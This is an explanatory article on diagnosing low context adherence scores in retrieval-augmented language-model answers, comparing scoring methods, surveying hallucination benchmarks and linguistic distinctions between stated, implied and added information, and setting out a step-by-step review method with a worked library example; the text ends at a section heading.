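# Diagnosing Low Context Adherence: Finding Unsupported Statements and Telling Implied from Stated Information

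## What does a low context adherence score measure?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It can answer many questions from the text it was trained on, but organisations often want answers that come from specific documents, such as a hospital's guidelines or a single contract at a law firm. Developers therefore supply the documents along with the question and instruct the model to answer only from them.

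Applications usually give a model text to answer from through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search program finds the passages in a document store that best match the user's question and adds them to the model's input. In other applications, the user uploads a whole document, or the model queries a database and receives the result. The context is all the text the model received to answer from, whatever its source. Context adherence is the degree to which an answer says only what its context supports. Researchers also call it faithfulness or groundedness.

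Context adherence measures whether the provided text supports an answer, which is different from whether the answer is true. Suppose a company's travel policy allows 150 euros a night for hotels, and an employee asks about a trip to Paris. The model replies that the limit is 150 euros and that many hotels in central Paris cost more. The remark about Paris prices is true, but nothing in the policy supports it, so the answer is not fully adherent. Now suppose the company raised the limit to 180 euros last month without updating the document. An answer that gives only the old limit is false but fully adherent. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this standard strictly in its test of document-based answers, requiring models to leave out knowledge from training even where it conflicts with the document.

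### Where the name comes from

The term "context adherence" comes from Galileo, a company that sells software for testing language-model applications. *ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023), a paper by two of its staff, proposed two metrics for hallucinations, which are claims a model makes without a proper basis. "Correctness" was for open-domain hallucinations, meaning false claims about the world, and "adherence" was for closed-domain hallucinations, where the model strays from a reference text. Adherence appeared in Galileo's product as Context Adherence.

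Galileo still defines context adherence as a measure of closed-domain hallucinations, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer at or near 1 contains only information given in the context. An answer at or near 0 is "likely to contain facts not included in the context". The definition doesn't cover scores in between. The meaning of a score such as 0.67 depends on how the software calculated it, and two methods are common.

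### Two routes to 0.67

One is a simple proportion, here called the claim ratio. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a directory kept by the intergovernmental economic organisation, gives the formula under the name faithfulness:

faithfulness = (claims in the answer that the context supports) ÷ (all claims in the answer)

Software splits the answer into claims, which are single statements that a reader can check separately. A checker, which is a model, then judges whether the context supports each claim. The score is the fraction of claims the checker accepts. If it accepts four of six, the score is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, and a reviewer knows to look for the two claims it found unsupported.

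The other method is ChainPoll, which Friel and Sanyal introduced. The software prompts a judge (a general language model used as a checker) to reason step by step about whether the context supports the answer as a whole, then answer yes or no. It repeats the same prompt several times and averages the verdicts. In Galileo's example, two runs end in yes and one in no, which gives a score of 0.667.

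That number counts runs of the judge. It carries no information about how many claims lack support. The answer may contain one unsupported claim that two runs overlooked, or several, or none at all if the dissenting run made a mistake. Three verdicts also allow only four possible scores: 0, 0.333, 0.667 and 1. (Human labels can behave in the same way, where several people vote on an answer and someone averages the votes.)

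Galileo treats the average as a sign of the judge's certainty, which it is, but only a rough one with so few runs. Suppose each run has a 90% chance of returning yes, independently of the others. Three runs will return two yeses and one no about 24% of the time. If each run is a coin toss, that happens about 38% of the time. A single score of 0.667 is therefore weak evidence of whether the judge is fairly confident or guessing.

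The score can also look certain when it is wrong, because a judge that tends to misread a certain kind of passage will agree on the mistake across its runs. Galileo justifies the method by arguing that valid chains of reasoning all lead to the right answer, while invalid ones scatter. That argument works well for an arithmetic problem, which has many possible wrong answers, but a yes-or-no question has only one.

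Friel and Sanyal's results are now of historical interest, since they tested ChainPoll in October 2023 with gpt-3.5-turbo as the judge, typically running it five times per answer. Their closed-domain tests used questions about Covid-19, each with four retrieved passages, and reading questions that require steps such as subtracting one number in a passage from another. They reported AUROC, the chance that a metric ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. ChainPoll reached 0.789 on the closed-domain tests, against 0.675 for the next best method, and 0.781 across all tests, including open-domain ones. In the paper, "yes" meant that the judge had found a hallucination, so a high score was bad. The older documentation for Galileo's *Context Adherence Plus* uses the opposite scale, on which the score is the share of runs that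 judged the answer grounded and a high score is good.

### When one unsupported claim fails the whole answer

Some benchmarks use a stricter rule. Jacovi and colleagues mark an answer as accurate only if every claim in it is grounded in the prompt or needs no grounding. Each answer passes or fails as a whole, so a score of 67% means that two thirds of the answers in a set passed.

Answer length affects these rules very differently, as the table shows for three lengths. The middle column gives the claim ratio when exactly one claim lacks support. The right-hand column gives the chance of passing the all-or-nothing rule if each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported (0.98 raised to the number of claims).

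| Claims in the answer | Claim ratio with one unsupported claim | Chance of passing the all-or-nothing rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 67% |
| 50 | 0.98 | 36% |

A long answer can therefore contain an invented statement and still have a claim ratio of 0.98. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a model that writes long answers will fail far more often than one that writes short ones, even if each claim is equally likely to be supported. The ChainPoll score has no fixed relation to length. One unsupported claim should turn every verdict to no, however long the answer is, but in practice the score depends on whether each run detects the claim. A longer answer gives the judge more chances to miss an unsupported claim or wrongly reject a supported one.

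The choice of rule can move a score from one end of the scale to the other. Galileo describes a question about the risk factors for infection found in "the second case-controlled study" among a set of medical documents. The model named a recent hospital stay, living in a nursing home, and antibiotic use. The documents mention all three, but not as findings of that study. ChainPoll scored the answer 0, while RAGAS, a rival tool that uses the claim ratio, scored it 1.0. RAGAS had split the answer into four claims, none of which kept the model's mistaken link between the risk factors and the second study. A third tool, TruLens, rates each sentence's overlap with the context out of ten, and it gave the answer's only sentence an 8.

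This example shows that splitting an answer into claims can remove the words that made the answer wrong. It is not evidence about which tool is better in general, because Galileo sells ChainPoll and picked the example. The claim ratio can also be too low. According to Galileo, RAGAS gave 0 to answers such as "I don't know", usually because the splitting step produced no claims to count. A reviewer would find no unsupported statement in such an answer.

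### How often leading models add unsupported statements

Two public leaderboards give an idea of the current rates. Their latest detailed figures date from late 2025, so they don't cover models released since then.

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, asks models to summarise more than 7,700 articles using only the text supplied. Its own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The published rate is the percentage of summaries, not of claims, that count as hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Several larger models did worse, with Gemini 3 Pro at 13.6% and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all above 10%. Rates generally rose with the length of the article. This may be partly because Vectara allows a summary to run to 20% of the original's length, and a longer summary has room for more claims.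 Long articles may also be harder to summarise.

Jacovi and colleagues' benchmark, FACTS Grounding, sets a broader task. Models answer questions about a document, summarise it or rewrite it, usually at some length, and the all-or-nothing rule applies. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores from a second version with newer judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%, followed by GPT-5 with 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%, Claude 4.5 Opus with 62.1% and GPT-5.1 with 50.0%.

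Subtracting these scores from 100 overstates how often models add something unsupported to their answers. Even for the best model, the result is a quarter of answers, but this includes answers that dodge the user's request, which count as failures so that models can't score well by saying very little. The judges also reject many sound answers. When Cheng and colleagues compared their two judges with human ratings on 320 answers, GPT-5 rejected about 27% of the answers that people had accepted as grounded, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected about 17%. Both judges also passed some answers that people had rejected, which lowers the figure.

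Gemini 3 Pro thus fails 31% of the time on one leaderboard and 13.6% on the other. Both figures describe whole answers, but the tasks, the judges and the treatment of evasive replies differ. Vectara, for example, leaves refusals out of its rate. The two leaderboards do support the modest conclusion that, as of late 2025, leading models working from supplied documents still added unsupported material often enough that an organisation handling thousands of answers would see it every day.

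### Why a score is not enough to act on

Neither a claim ratio nor a ChainPoll average identifies which statement lowered the score. Some tools supply an explanation with the score, but this can mislead. The older version of Galileo's metric showed the user one of the judge's explanations, always one that agreed with the majority of the verdicts. With a score of 0.667, the user would read an argument that the answer was grounded and would not see the objection that had lowered the score.

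The score may also be wrong. Galileo has compared judge models with expert labels on its own RAG examples. GPT-4.1, one of the best performers, flagged about 89% of the answers that experts considered non-adherent, but also about 10% of those they considered adherent. When most answers are sound, even these error rates produce many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 answers contained something unsupported, a judge with these error rates would flag about 89 of them, along with about 92 of the 900 sound ones. Roughly half of its warnings would be false alarms, so a developer who rewrote a prompt after every low score would be trying to fix a sound answer about half the time.

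Galileo cautions that a lower ChainPoll score does not necessarily mean a worse answer, particularly for a single example. It recommends using the scores to choose answers for review or to compare whole test runs. Both uses make sense because a reviewer can correct a false alarm, and averaging over many answers reduces the effect of random errors in individual scores.

Even a correct low score doesn't identify the cause. For low scores, Galileo advises making sure the document store holds the information needed and telling the model more firmly to stick to the context. The first remedy suits a model that filled a gap in its documents, and the second suits a model that had the information it needed but added to it anyway. A claim ratio falls by the same amount whether the rejected claim is an invented figure, a true fact from outside the documents, or a valid conclusion from the documents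 that the checker failed to recognise.

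## What is the difference between stated, implied and added information?

The verdicts "supported" and "unsupported" don't show why a checker rejected a claim. Most of the finer categories that researchers use build on natural language inference, a standard task in which a person or program reads one text, the premise, and decides how a second text, the hypothesis, relates to it. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual three verdicts. A hypothesis is entailed if it is definitely correct given the premise, contradicted if it is definitely incorrect, and neutral otherwise.

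The travel policy allows 150 euros a night for hotels. This entails that a room at 170 euros is over the limit, and it contradicts the claim that the limit is 200 euros. The remark that many hotels in central Paris cost more than 150 euros is neutral, and so is a claim the model made up, such as that the finance director set the limit in 2019. The label "neutral" therefore covers both true facts from outside the policy and inventions. "Entailed" has a similar problem, because it covers both sentences copied from the policy and conclusions the reader has to work out.

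Some researchers also use a looser standard of entailment. Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, trace it to a 2006 definition, under which a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader with common background knowledge would find the hypothesis "most likely true". Many later datasets adopted this common-sense standard, partly because untrained people can apply it. A checker trained on such data may accept claims that rest partly on common knowledge.

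### Six classes for a statement

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, divide each of the labels "entailed" and "neutral" in two. They designed their scheme for labelling sentences in summaries, but it works for any claim and any context. D is the source document, E is knowledge about the outside world, E ∪ D is the two combined, and s is the sentence under test. ⊨ means "logically implies", ⊭ means "does not logically imply", and ¬s means "s is false".

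| Class | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and every event, relation or state in s has an equivalent in D | The document states it in the same or equivalent words |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but s is not explicitly supported | It must be true if the document is true, but the reader has to take a step of reasoning |
| Dependent on outside knowledge | D ⊭ s, but E ∪ D ⊨ s | It follows only once the reader adds true facts about the world |
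| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s, and E ∪ D ⊭ s | Neither the document nor outside knowledge supports it, and the document does not rule it out |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | It must be false if the document is true |
| Ambiguous | No single formula | Two reasonable readings fall into different classes |

Ding and colleagues exclude knowledge of language from E. Word meanings, grammar and normal language use are background to every document, so a reader who uses the fact that a jet is an aircraft has not added anything.

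They also assume that D and E do not conflict, which is not always true. Suppose the company has raised its hotel limit to 180 euros but left the old figure in the policy. The claim "the limit is 180 euros" then fits two formulas, because the document implies that it is false and outside knowledge implies that it is true. Since context adherence measures agreement with the document, a reviewer should call the claim contradicting.

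The label "fabricated" sounds harsher than its definition, because the class includes true statements that nobody can confirm as well as false statements about matters the document doesn't cover. In the study, E consisted of what the annotators could find through a web search and support with a reliable page. A correct statement about a company's unpublished plans would therefore count as fabricated if the document didn't support it.

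### The classes applied to real summaries

Ding and colleagues' annotators followed a decision tree. They first asked whether a sentence contained any fact to check. Sentences with none, such as "Would you like to learn more?", received a separate label and were left out of the evaluation.

If a sentence had factual content, the annotators then asked whether the document supported it. For example, one news article reported that officials in Moscow had opened the "black box" of a Su-24 jet on Friday, and elsewhere that F-16 fighters had shot the jet down on 24 November. A summary combined the opening of the black box and the date the jet was shot down in one sentence. That sentence is explicitly supported because each part has an equivalent in the article, though in different places.

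Implicit support requires a little inference from the reader. Another article covered the award of the 2021 athletics world championships to Eugene without a bidding process, and mentioned that Osaka had received the 2007 championships the same way. According to the summary, this was not the first time a city had received the championships without bidding. The article doesn't state this, but it follows from the two awards and their dates.

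If the document did not support a sentence, the annotators looked for outside facts that would support it when combined with the document. For example, an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus described him as "the youngest person to wear a green jacket", in 1963, and reported that he collected his sixth in 1986. The summary said he had won the Masters Tournament six times. That conclusion requires outside knowledge that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. Annotators applied this label to about 9% of sentences and had to give a web address for the missing fact each time.

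A summary of the same golf article contained a fabrication. According to the article, players made five holes-in-one in a single day, equalling a record from 2002, and Camilo Villegas made two of them. The summary reported that Villegas had tied the record with his two, but the record was for the day's total. A fabricated claim can use only names and numbers that appear in the document, so searching the document for a claim's words is a poor test of support.

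A contradiction can be just as small. An article described Jose Aldo's featherweight title fight with Conor McGregor as Aldo's eighth defence of his belt, but the summary attributed the eighth defence to McGregor.

The annotators called a sentence ambiguous when different readings of it led to different labels. According to one summary, a chemical plant had moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article states this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but doesn't support it if 2007 is the year of the move. A reviewer can't settle which reading is right by rereading the article, because the ambiguity is in the summary.

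Ding and colleagues label whole sentences, and a document implies a sentence only if it implies every part of it. The Nicklaus sentence also repeated the article's explicit statement that he was the youngest to wear the jacket, but the Masters claim determined the label for the whole sentence. A reviewer who splits the sentence into claims can label each one separately.

Entailment also runs in one direction. In their instructions to models acting as checkers, Ding and colleagues allow a sentence to be weaker or less certain than the document, but never stronger. If a report finds that a drug reduces pain by 30%, a summary can leave out the figure, but if the report finds only that the drug "may reduce pain", the summary can't drop the "may". The annotators treated a quotation with a clear source as reliable, so a summary could repeat its content as fact. A stricter reader would object that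 an article quoting a minister implies only that the minister made the statement.

### A wider definition of "implied"

Havaldar and colleagues also divide entailment into explicit and implied, but they set a different limit on what counts as implied. They call an entailment explicit if it follows directly from the words and grammar of the premise. An implied entailment needs an additional mental step, which may involve logical reasoning, world knowledge, conversational pragmatics (what people usually mean by what they say) or figurative language.

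In one example by Havaldar and colleagues, a cashier asks Alex whether he has brought a bag. Alex curses himself for forgetting and says he needs to buy one. His need to buy a bag is explicit. Havaldar and colleagues consider it implied that the shop does not give bags away, although this does not strictly follow, since the shop might have free bags that are too flimsy for Alex's groceries. In another example, Sophie answers a party invitation with "I am too tired", which implies that she would prefer not to go.

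The two schemes classify the Nicklaus summary differently. Ding and colleagues place "Nicklaus won the Masters six times" outside what the article supports, because the reader must know about the jacket. Havaldar and colleagues' definition allows the reader to use that knowledge, so the same sentence would be an implied entailment. Two competent reviewers could therefore agree on all the facts and still reach opposite verdicts on the same claim.

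The schemes serve different purposes. Havaldar and colleagues want models to understand what people mean in conversation, which often depends on what is left unsaid. They built their dataset largely from indirect answers and social situations, and they acknowledge that an implied entailment may hold for some readers but not others, depending on culture and personal background. This variation is a serious drawback when the task is to decide whether an answer came from a particular document. The implied entailment category is still useful for describing how readers understand a text, but placing a claim in it does not establish that D ⊨ s.

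### What a writer suggests without saying

In conversation, a suggestion can feel as firm as a statement. The philosopher H. P. Grice introduced the term "implicature" for something a speaker means beyond what they say. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies that she has to work. Barb hasn't mentioned the party, but Alan will understand that she isn't going.

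Many implicatures depend on the choice of a weaker word over a stronger one. From "Jo ate some of the cake", most listeners conclude that Jo didn't eat all of it, because they expect a cooperative speaker who knew that Jo had finished the cake to say so. But the speaker can add "In fact, Jo ate all of it" without contradiction. Linguists call this cancelling the implicature. An entailment can't be cancelled this way. "Jo ate some of the cake" entails that Jo ate at least a little, so adding "In fact, Jo ate none of it" contradicts it.

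A reviewer can run the same test on an answer. Suppose the travel policy contains the sentence "Some managers can approve higher rates", and the model writes that not all managers can. The reviewer adds a denial of that claim to the policy's sentence: "Some managers can approve higher rates. In fact, all of them can." The two sentences are compatible, so the policy does not entail the model's claim.

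It is unclear how Ding and colleagues' scheme would classify the claim "not all managers can." They treat pragmatic knowledge as part of the document's background, which might seem to allow implicatures, but their formula for support requires logical implication. If the formula takes priority, the claim counts as fabricated unless outside facts confirm it. That label is severe for a natural reading of the sentence, but it prevents the model from presenting a hint as a rule.

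The word "some" can also mislead in the opposite direction. Jeretič and colleagues label each pair of sentences in their test set for both its logic and its pragmatic effect. Going from "all" to "some" is a logical entailment but a pragmatic contradiction. A summary can therefore follow logically from a document and still give an unfair account of it. If all sites passed according to an inspection report, and someone summarizes this as "some sites passed", the summary is true given the report, but most readers would conclude that some had failed.

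The cancellation test has exceptions. Context can cancel an implicature before anyone denies it. For example, in an interim report written halfway through testing, "some samples were positive" does not suggest that the rest were negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes implicatures that are entailed. If someone asks whether Tom is 65 or blind and the speaker replies "Tom is 65", the speaker implies that Tom is 65 or blind and cannot deny it without contradicting the reply. This second exception is harmless for a reviewer, because the context supports any claim it entails.

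Presuppositions are things a speaker takes for granted. "Jo's cat yawned" presupposes that Jo has a cat. Unlike an ordinary entailment, a presupposition normally survives when the sentence becomes a negation or a question. "Jo's cat didn't yawn" and "Did Jo's cat yawn?" both still presuppose that Jo has a cat, but neither supports the original sentence's entailment that something yawned. Presuppositions are very common in ordinary prose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on the subject. For example, the phrase "the Prime Minister of Trinidad and Tobago" presupposes that the country has one.

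Jeretič and colleagues report that scholars disagree on whether a presupposition is part of a sentence's literal meaning. A reviewer can avoid this dispute in simple cases. Denying that Jo has a cat would contradict "Jo's cat yawned," so a document containing that sentence implicitly supports the claim that she has one. Questions are harder because they can presuppose something without asserting anything. For example, "Has the company stopped selling the device?" presupposes past sales, but anyone who reports those sales as a fact is relying on the questioner's assumption.

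### What the words mean in their setting

A reviewer has to know what a claim means before testing it, and the words alone often don't settle this. According to Wilson and Sperber's *Relevance Theory* (2004), listeners fill in the rest by trying the most accessible interpretations first and stopping when one meets their expectation of relevance. The explicature is what a speaker explicitly conveys, once the listener has worked out details such as who "he" is and which sense of a word applies.

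In Wilson and Sperber's main example, Peter asks Mary whether John has paid back the money he owed her. "No," she says. "He forgot to go to the bank." Peter takes "he" to be John, "bank" to be a place that holds money rather than the side of a river, and the errand to be a trip to get cash. These steps give the explicature. Peter then supplies a premise that Mary left out, that someone who forgets to go to the bank may be unable to repay a debt, and concludes that this is why John hasn't paid. Wilson and Sperber class both the missing premise and the conclusion as implicatures.

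The conclusion is a strong implicature, because without it Mary's remark would not explain anything. The possibility that John will repay her after his next trip to the bank is a weak implicature, and Peter is partly responsible for drawing it. If a model summarised the exchange as "John will repay Mary when he next goes to the bank", the summary would turn this possibility into a commitment John had not made.

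Strong implicatures explain why the boundary between implied and added information is hard to see. Peter reaches his conclusion by combining Mary's words with a general fact about money, and a reader identifies the Masters by combining the golf article with a fact about jackets. Both inferences have roughly the form E ∪ D ⊨ s. The conclusion feels like part of the message because the writer expected the reader to supply the extra fact, but that fact is still not in the document.

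Havaldar and colleagues equate explicit entailments with explicatures, and implied entailments with implicatures plus the remaining entailments. But Borg objects in *Exploding Explicatures* that theorists define explicature in three ways that can give different results, so the line between stated and implied content is less exact than it appears in the formulas. Whether a valid conclusion is classed as explicit or implicit does not affect whether it is supported, since D ⊨ s in either case.

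### The "according to the source" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) describes a test that requires no formal logic. Annotators put "According to the source" in front of the statement and ask whether the result is accurate. Formally, a statement s is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence.

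The test applies to the explicature, the full claim an answer makes in its conversation, so the annotator has to work that out first. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". The full claim is that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. The source gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. His birthday had passed by November, so he was 25 and the claim passes. In the six-class scheme, it is implicitly supported.

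Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whether an answer was understandable before showing them the source. People who can see the source tend to fill in what a vague answer left out. An answer with an unclear "he" or "it" should fail this first step, because it makes no definite claim to check.

The annotators had to apply the test strictly. In one of their training examples, the source gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened, and the answer gives "late 1904". The correct verdict is that the source does not fully support the answer, because "late" is not in the source, even though the subway did open in October of that year. The annotators also had to reject answers that misrepresent the source through misleading wording or missing context. That rule would exclude the summary in which "some" sites passed inspection, which a purely logical test accepts.

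The weak point is the generic hearer, because no such person exists. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators differ in cultural background and expertise. In their example, a source lists the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring* (178 minutes), *The Two Towers* (179) and *The Return of the King* (201), and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all the figures are for the cinema versions. Someone who grew up with the films may not notice that they have added this information.

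Ding and colleagues criticise the test because only people familiar with golf would consider the Masters claim fully supported. They ask instead whether the claim needs an outside fact, regardless of who knows it. This removes much of the guesswork about what a typical reader knows, but it is still hard to separate knowledge of the world from knowledge of language. To a golf writer, "a green jacket" practically means "a Masters title". If that is part of the phrase's meaning, the claim needs no outside fact and the article supports it. Ding and colleagues treat the link as a fact about the world. Legal and medical reviewers will meet the same problem with technical terms, which are ordinary vocabulary to specialists but which other readers need the document to explain.

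### Two opposite uses of "implicit"

In discussions of model answers, "implicit" can describe what the context implies. It can also describe background knowledge that is true, and perhaps familiar to everyone, but absent from the context. Under the travel policy, "a room at 170 euros is over the limit" is implicit in the first sense. "Many hotels in central Paris cost more than 150 euros" is implicit only in the second sense, so the policy does not support it.

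Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, distinguish implied from added information, although they don't call added information "implicit". They don't count anything a reader can infer from the document as a hallucination. They call correct information that is missing from the document a "factual hallucination". For example, one of their models correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, but the article gave no year. Maynez and colleagues argue that such additions are acceptable if they improve a summary. That is a view about what summaries should do, and the article still doesn't imply the date.

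FaithBench, an earlier collection of labelled summaries, puts both senses under one label. Its "benign" category covers hallucinations that a reader would find acceptable because they are "supported by world knowledge, common sense, or logical reasoning". The category includes facts the model brought from elsewhere and conclusions that follow logically from the document alone, which are not hallucinations by Maynez and colleagues' definition. A reviewer who marks a claim "implicit" should therefore also record either the sentence in the context that implies it or the fact missing from the context.

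## How do you find the unsupported statements in an answer, step by step?

Software vendors give only brief advice on what to do about a low context adherence score. Future AGI's documentation page *Context Adherence* tells developers to start by identifying unsupported statements and to check whether information is implicit or explicit. Doing this reliably takes eight steps. A person can follow them with a spreadsheet, and automatic checkers use many of the same steps.

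An invented example runs through all eight. A father asks an assistant what he should know before his 14-year-old son starts studying at the local library. The assistant receives this page as context:

> Harlow library opened on 3 May 2019. On weekdays, it closes at 6 pm and the café shuts an hour earlier. Membership costs £12 a year. Under-16s pay nothing. We have refurbished some study rooms. Visitors cannot book rooms online.

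The answer reads:

> Happy to help! Harlow library opened in 2019 and is in Essex. Membership is £12 a year, but your son can join free. The café shuts at 5 pm on weekdays, and the library closes at 6 pm on Saturdays. Some study rooms still await refurbishment, but you can book them online. Enjoy your visit!

### 1. Recover the context the model saw

The reviewer needs the exact input from the application's log, including the retrieved passages as the software cut them, the conversation so far and the results of any tools. If the log had kept only the library page, the claim that the son can join free would look partly invented, because his age was in the father's question and not on the page. A flight time from a database query would also look unsupported if the log omitted the query's result.

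The opposite mistake makes invented claims look supported. Suppose the software had cut off the library page after the café's hours, so the model never received the £12 fee. A reviewer who opened the full page would find the fee and accept the model's guess as supported. The same can happen if someone has edited the page since the model answered.

This risk remains when you use evaluation software. The *Context faithfulness* check in Promptfoo, a testing tool, compares the answer with the text the tester supplies as context. If that text differs from what the model received, the score doesn't measure how well the answer adheres to the model's actual context.

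Earlier turns of a conversation also matter because some failures cannot appear in a single turn. An assistant may contradict its own earlier answer, for example, or forget a limit the user set several turns before. For this reason, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, built a test from multi-turn conversations about reference documents.

Workplace reviewers also have to ignore what they remember. Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *WINSYN*, point out that relevant information about a project often exists only in people's heads or in unrecorded conversations. A reviewer who attended a project meeting may accept a claim that the model could not have derived from the emails it was given.

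### 2. Set aside sentences with no factual content

No document could support "Happy to help!" or "Enjoy your visit!" If a checker counted both as unsupported claims, the score for an answer with six supported claims out of eight would fall from 0.75 to 0.60. *DecMetrics* (2025) calls this kind of effect a potentially unfair penalty.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) builds this step into Claimify, a Microsoft Research method for extracting claims with a language model. For each sentence, the model either marks it as having nothing to check, returns it unchanged, or rewrites it to keep only the checkable part. In one example, a sentence described an explosion that can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second. Claimify kept the figure and dropped "mind blowing".

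Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on answers from Microsoft Copilot, in which annotators had found a factual claim in 63% of sentences. Claimify correctly set aside 88% of the sentences without a claim. Two older methods, SAFE and DnD, have no instructions for such sentences and set aside only 7% and 3%. The method from *VERISCORE* (2024) set aside 98%, but it also skipped about a third of the sentences that did contain a claim, so anything invented in those would have gone unchecked.

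However, Claimify's definition of checkable content is too narrow for context adherence. It serves fact-checkers who compare claims with evidence from the web, so it leaves out opinions, advice and speculation. *ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts added opinions and recommendations as errors, such as "This decision was a wise and fair move" when the document contains no such judgement. If an assistant tells a patient to stop taking a drug, the reviewer should check whether the leaflet contains that advice.

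Claimify's annotators also excluded statements saying that a search had found nothing. But in an answer based on documents, "the policy doesn't mention parking" is a claim about the context, and a reviewer can check it by reading the policy. It is safest to set aside only greetings, offers, questions and similar remarks.

### 3. Split the rest into claims

Each of the four remaining sentences in the library answer contains two claims, so splitting them gives eight claims to check. Checking each claim separately keeps an unsupported one from being accepted because the other half of its sentence is supported. *Distill and Align Decomposition* reports this problem in its error analysis, where the checker tended to accept unsplit statements when there was evidence for only some of their parts.

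Yin and colleagues measured the benefit on three-sentence news summaries. They had their checker judge each sentence separately and failed the summary if any sentence failed. Balanced accuracy rose from 64.3% to 69.0%, compared with judging the summary as a whole. (Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of supported items that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported items that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%.)

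It is hard to know when to stop splitting a sentence into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson divide a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York into one claim for each state, then show that someone could keep splitting until they reach "California exists". Such trivial claims inflate a score. If a reviewer splits the claim about the library's fee into "there is a membership", "it has a fee" and "the fee is £12 a year", a score of 6/8 becomes 8/10 although the answer hasn't changed.

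Over-splitting can also count one error more than once, since a single invented fee would then appear in several unsupported claims. In *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024), one method split a set of chatbot answers into 5.1 claims each on average, and another split the same answers into 8.7. At those averages, one unsupported claim would lower the claim ratio by about 0.20 with the first method and 0.12 with the second. Scores are therefore comparable only if the same method produced the claims.

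#### How splitting hides and creates errors

Hu and colleagues examined cases where a checker judged a whole text correctly but made mistakes after the text was split into claims. They found claims that had lost context or logical links, claims that were vague or had changed in meaning, and redundant fragments.

Lost links are especially dangerous because the context can still support every remaining piece. Suppose the library answer had said that visitors cannot book rooms online because staff have refurbished some of them. Both facts are on the page, but the causal link between them is not, so a reviewer should list that link as a separate claim. The risk factors in Galileo's medical example passed for a similar reason, after splitting had detached them from the study the user asked about.

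Splitters also leave things out. Metropolitansky and Larson broke sentences into pieces of information and counted how many of the checkable pieces appeared in the extracted claims. Claimify covered 88%, and the method from *VERISCORE* covered 56%. After splitting an answer, a reviewer should reread it and check that each piece of information appears in the claims.

Some extracted claims are not in the answer. A language model judged that 99% of Claimify's claims followed from their source sentence and its surroundings, against 97% for SAFE and 89% for DnD. The judge disagreed with Metropolitansky and Larson's own labels on 5 of 80 claims, so small differences mean little, but DnD's result is clearly worse. With a splitter like DnD, a checker may reject a claim that was never in the answer. The reviewer should compare every rejected claim with the original sentence before counting it as the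 model's error.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take two sensible precautions in *RT4CHART* when splitting an answer into claims. They give the splitter the answer but not the context, so it can't change a claim to fit the evidence. They also instruct it to keep negations, quantities, times and words such as "may".

#### Whether splitting is worth the trouble

Splitting doesn't always make a checker more accurate. Hu and colleagues tried three splitting methods on claims from Wikipedia. The finest splitting raised balanced accuracy from 54.8% to 56.9% with a weak checker but lowered it from 80.0% to 71.1% with a stronger one. Their software searched for new evidence for each claim, so poor search results may explain part of the drop. *MiniCheck* (2024) avoids that problem by giving the checker fixed documents. It reports that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed results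 for smaller checkers, at two to four times the cost.

These results come from older models and concern the accuracy of a verdict on a whole text. A developer who only wants to know whether an answer passes may do as well without splitting it, but someone who has to correct the answer still needs to know which statement failed.

### 4. Restore pronouns and conditions

Splitting often produces a claim that nobody can check without the surrounding text. *VERISCORE* gives the example "His notable film credits include The Game", which an earlier method extracted from a biography of Lanny Flaherty. *CREDENCE* (2026) uses a simple rule to repair such claims. Splitting a sentence about Albert Einstein produces "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", and the rule replaces "He" with Einstein's name. Researchers call this kind of repair decontextualisation.

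In the library answer, "your son can join free" becomes "a 14-year-old can join Harlow library free", and "you can book them online" becomes "visitors can book study rooms online". "Them" might mean only the rooms awaiting refurbishment, but both readings get the same verdict because the page rules out online booking for every room.

When a sentence's possible readings would get different verdicts, Claimify checks whether a group of readers would probably agree on one of them. If not, it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. That is reasonable for a fact-checker who wants only reliable claims, but someone diagnosing an answer should keep the sentence and mark it ambiguous.

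Claimify puts inferred words in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". This is worth copying because the brackets show which words the reviewer added and may have got wrong.

#### Missing conditions

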